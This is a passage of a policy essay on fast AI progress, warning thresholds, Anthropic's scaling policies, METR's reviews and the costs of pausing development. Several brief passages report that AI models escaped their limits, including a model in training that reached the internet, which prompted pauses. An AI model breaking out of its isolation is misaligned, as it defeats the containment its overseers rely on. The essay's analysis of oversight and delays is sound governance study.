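The effect is considerable even at the speeds METR estimated for Anthropic. Suppose the first warning of a capability used to come 12 months before it mattered, and a good study takes 10 months. The study would finish in time without any delay. If progress becomes twice as fast, the warning comes only six months ahead, and the company has to wait four months for the result. During that wait, rivals also moving at twice the old speed make as much progress as they used to make in eight months. Faster progress therefore makes a delay more likely to be needed and increases the ground a company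 loses during each month of it.

The actual delays of 2026 were short compared with the studies they might have made room for.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | A few weeks in August | The July attack and concern about Astra's cyber ability |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days in September | A model in training reached the internet |
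| GPT-6.1 Astra | At least 51 days by 18 November | The company's own tests |

The laboratory trial with novices would have taken 87 days even if the paper had come out a month after the last session. None of these delays had lasted that long by mid-November. The September suspension gave engineers 11 days to repair the isolation, but testers could not use that time to learn more about how the models behaved, because OpenAI had stopped evaluating the models as well as training them.

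Companies seem to find it easier to withhold part of a model than all of it. OpenAI could sell the standard version of Astra while keeping the most dangerous cyber abilities for a few testers. Anthropic could offer customers Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Such arrangements cost much less than a complete stop, so a company can keep them up for longer while competing. They work best when the danger comes from what customers might ask a model to do, and help little when it comes from the model's own behaviour, since the version that staff use inside the company may be the least restricted.

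The cases count against the strongest form of Rodriguez's argument. Competition was intense throughout 2026, yet OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month. But most of the other pauses began only after a model had escaped its limits, when the company's reputation and its relations with governments were also at stake. It is much less certain that a company would wait months for a study if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI has said it will push for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. Such standards would spread the burden of waiting across its competitors.

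## Warning thresholds and rules for deciding on incomplete evidence

A company willing to wait still has to know when to start. Once a dangerous ability is obvious, it may be too late to finish a study or build safeguards. Several AI companies therefore decide in advance which test results should trigger which precautions. Governments have a similar problem when they choose what to require of developers before there is conclusive evidence of harm.

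### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put certain protections in place before going further if a model has a certain capability. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example from Google DeepMind's first safety framework. The company planned to test, among other abilities, whether a model could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations. A positive result could lead to stronger safeguards.

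Someone who expects the ability to arrive next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both accept such a commitment, which imposes little burden until a model comes close to having that ability.

Precautions take time to prepare, so a developer can't wait until a model has a dangerous ability to start preparing them. The developer therefore sets a warning threshold at a lower level of capability, which models should reach first. This works only if capability grows slowly enough between the warning threshold and the dangerous level for someone to test a model in that range and for the developer to act on the result.

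The precautions also have to work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in a classifier, a program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap earlier, and Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, even a timely warning would have led to weaker protection than the company thought it had.

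### How speed changes the safety margin

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months (183 days), and a model falls just short of the threshold in one test. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, slightly slower than METR's long-run figure of 196 days, it grows about 1.8-fold before the next test. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 4.2-fold.

The developer then needs time to respond, for example by tightening security. To be safe, the dangerous level has to be above the warning threshold by a factor of at least

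2^((time between tests + time to respond) / *D*),

where *D* is the doubling time. The table assumes that the response takes 60 days.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests, doubling every 207 days | Growth between tests, doubling every 89 days | Margin needed at the slower rate | Margin needed at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 days | 1.8 times | 4.2 times | 2.3 times | 6.6 times |
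| 91 days | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

If an eight-hour time horizon were dangerous, a developer that tested twice a year would need to set its warning at about 3.5 hours under the slower growth rate and 1.2 hours under the faster one. With monthly tests, it could set the warning at about four hours even under the faster rate. Testing more often than that would help little, and preparing precautions in advance would help more, because most of the remaining margin is the time needed to respond.

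If a threshold is low, more models will cross it despite being harmless, and a company that has to take expensive precautions for those models will be tempted to raise the threshold.

The calculation also assumes steady growth. Claude Mythos Preview was announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and had four times its 80% time horizon. On the faster trend, that gain would have taken almost six months. If a developer had set its warning threshold at half the dangerous level and tested each new model, a single model could have been the first to cross both.

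### Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, based its testing schedule mainly on effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase, including during training. It aimed to set its warning thresholds at one-sixth of the effective computation at which a model would have the dangerous capabilities it was worried about. If a model narrowly missed a threshold, its effective computation could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

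Tying tests to computation makes them more frequent when growth speeds up. A fourfold increase in effective computation takes eight months if computation grows eightfold a year, but four months if it grows 64-fold, which is twice as many doublings a year. But the factor of six protects only against abilities that improve gradually with computation. In the small models described earlier, some abilities appeared within 1% of a training run.

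In October 2024, the second version kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Six months is close to the 183 days in the table, so the longer interval made little difference at the old rate of growth but a large difference at the new rate.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 2026, relies more on argument than on fixed triggers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and keeps a roadmap of its safety plans, and the chief executive and the board, among others, can veto large advances in capability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it would like all developers to be required to do. Thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments"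 because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Karnofsky defends this flexibility in his essay. He compares early safety policies to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He thinks critics should ask how often companies improve their policies instead of demanding immediate rigour. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His argument is convincing for vague early thresholds, which need revision. It is less convincing when a company revises a threshold just as its models approach it, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or found the old threshold inconvenient.

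Anthropic has revised its thresholds this year, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the updated threshold for automated AI research. The report also lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its safety case. This limitation is serious because Anthropic bases its view that the new models have no severe hidden misalignment partly on its experience with earlier ones.

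Thresholds also cover only the risks that a company chooses to track. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that the August report's main categories are autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone would not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. The clearest capability jump of 2026 was Mythos Preview's improvement at breaking into computers.

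The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to forecast risks as well as test for them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of their existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also run lighter evaluations at points they choose during development, such as after a certain time or amount of computation.

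A dated estimate is useful when growth is foreseeable, because a team could begin a year-long trial before the first warning appears in a test. But the company has to keep the estimate current, because faster growth brings the date forward. The code's estimates also cover broad tiers of risk rather than the particular skill a study would have to measure.

### METR's review of the August Risk Report

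The most informative dispute about an early warning so far concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Cotra explains that, under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research. According to Rodriguez, the company planned that by then it would have made its models much harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

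Crossing the threshold is a sign that research might soon speed up further. The crossing is not itself a catastrophe, and the precautions are meant for what could follow it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, although Claude already wrote a large majority of the code the company merged into its products. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but rud.is found the company noticeably less sure than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. These tests can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much, so Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of how much faster its staff worked.

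METR studied a private version of the Risk Report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The evidence METR could publish was mainly the benchmark scores and the staff polls, with the polls carrying much less weight. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model reported productivity gains about twice those reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

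The two assessments differ less than they first appear to. Both found a low risk of catastrophe, and METR did not claim that the July models had definitely crossed the threshold. METR also had the advantage of looking back in the autumn, when it could include models that Anthropic had finished after July, and a trend is easier to see with more data points. Cotra went further than her colleagues and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

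The delay in recognising a warning can use up much of the margin. If the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic announced this 118 days later, on 10 November. A time horizon that doubled every 89 days would have grown about 2.5-fold in between. The policy sensibly lets Anthropic count progress that it expects but has not yet measured, since a company that acts only on measured acceleration will always act late.

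An earlier review shows that even a reassuring conclusion can be hard to support. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on additional non-public material and finds that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and Anthropic's counting of one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

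METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before AI takes over the research.

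In both cases the company could decide what the reviewers saw. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of employees. This should help them notice a change sooner than they would through occasional reviews, but the access is still at Anthropic's discretion.

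### Rules for acting before the evidence is complete

Some people want governments to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said the approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted new rules only once people understood the marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A rule based on a wrong guess could block real benefits without protecting anyone, possibly for a long time. Karnofsky, who does not want to wait, accepts that laws are hard to correct because each revision starts a new political fight.

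Waiting for harm works best when the first harms are small and frequent, and works badly for rare disasters. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A good record over a few months of AI use is similarly weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and the record starts over with each new model.

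A precautionary rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a model is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this for speculative risks. They argue, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from AGI, because there are no past data to calibrate an estimate. If they are right, a government that demanded proof of safety would have no principled way to decide when a developer had provided enough.

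Karnofsky points out that risk management took decades to mature in other industries. Stopping AI development until its risk management matures could therefore mean stopping for decades, while postponing all regulation until then could leave AI without rules for as long. He prefers measures that a government can adopt early and adjust, such as requiring outside audits but leaving the details to companies, or setting up an institute that publishes advice but cannot enforce it.

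Another approach is to collect evidence first. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 co-authors, 2024) argues that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. It calls for research on marginal risk, a registry, evaluations, incident reporting, and a plan that matches policies to possible future conditions.

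Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would meet it. Companies hold much of the relevant data and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues therefore want laws to require the gathering of evidence first and restrict AI itself later, and they propose 15 goals for such laws. They distinguish rules about process, such as duties to document and disclose, from rules about substance, which limit what a company may build or release.

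They also compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The two groups want much the same evaluations and incident reports. They differ mainly over whether governments should require them now, since the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in them.

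Requirements to gather evidence are attractive when capability grows quickly, because work can begin before anyone agrees on how dangerous a model is. Their main effect is to let studies start earlier, though they do not shorten a year-long trial. A regulator or outside researcher who sees checkpoints and incident reports can start a study months earlier than one who waits for the release.

A company can also favor choices that it can reverse. If it offers a model to a small group on its own servers, without publishing the weights, it can learn from real use and still withdraw the model. Staged release suits harms that appear early and can be stopped, but it is a poor way to learn about a harm that would be irreversible the first time it happened, or about a model that is most dangerous inside the company.

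### Amodei's proposal to slow development

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up (quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

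A second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

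A fixed wait before each new model can be used has the largest effect when development is fastest. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the last one, and AI later cuts this to 15 days. Without a wait, new models would come six times as often. With a 75-day wait, the cycle would shrink from 165 days to 90, so they would come only about 1.8 times as often. With a 14-day wait, it would shrink from 104 days to 29, so they would come about 3.6 times as often. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker in practice because staff could keep using the previous model during the wait.

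Two weeks is enough for automated tests and a short review by outsiders. A 90-day wait would be enough for METR's 11-week assessment, or for the laboratory trial with novices if its organisers reported within a month of the last session, but that trial actually took 237 days.

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which would make it an exception in 2026, when companies mostly paused after something had gone wrong. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

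Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts, so they have to take Anthropic's word for both. The article accepts that the company probably moved the date, because it had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also cites Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Four months would have been long enough for several of the studies described earlier, but a delay that long would be harder to accept with rivals close behind.

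Other critics worry about who would enforce a legal limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the plan depends on a regulator nobody controls, and that large companies would help write rules that keep smaller ones out. If Anthropic delayed a model alone while rivals continued at full speed, it would have time to study that model, but society would gain little extra time to prepare for AI in general. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

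### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show when a company should wait for a study. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause serious harm, *d* the chance that the study would find the problem in time to avert that harm, and *H* the size of the loss. Let *B* be the benefit forgone in each month of delay and *t* the number of months. Waiting pays if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *B* × *t*.

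The left side is the harm the study can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from the delay. In an invented example, *p* = 0.02, *H* = 1,000, *B* = 1 and *t* = 6.

| Study | *d* | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, fairly likely to find the problem | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Six months, less likely to find it | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | No |
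| One month, still less likely to find it | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

For the six-month study, the break-even value of *d* is 0.3. Rapid change can push *d* below that, because the company may replace the model before researchers report their results, or the study may focus on an ability that turns out not to be the dangerous one. A quick study can then be worth more than a slower, more thorough one, as the third row shows for a study with only a 10% chance of finding the problem.

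The case for waiting for a slow study can therefore fail even when the model is no safer. Suppose a better model will replace this one after 12 months, which limits the current model's total benefit to 12. The expected harm from releasing it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so releasing it immediately gives 12 − 20 = −8. Waiting six months for the study with *d* = 0.2 reduces the benefit to about 6 and the expected harm to about 16, for a worse total of −10. Not releasing the model at all gives 0, which is better than either.

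If the total benefit were 50, immediate release would give +30 and be the best of the three choices. The result depends heavily on *p* and *H*, which nobody has measured for the gravest risks. With *d* = 0.5, waiting six months is worthwhile if *p* is above 1.2%, but few experts could say with confidence whether the true chance is 1% or 2%. A company bears only part of *H* but loses its own share of *B* each month it waits, so release can be better for the company when waiting would be better for society.
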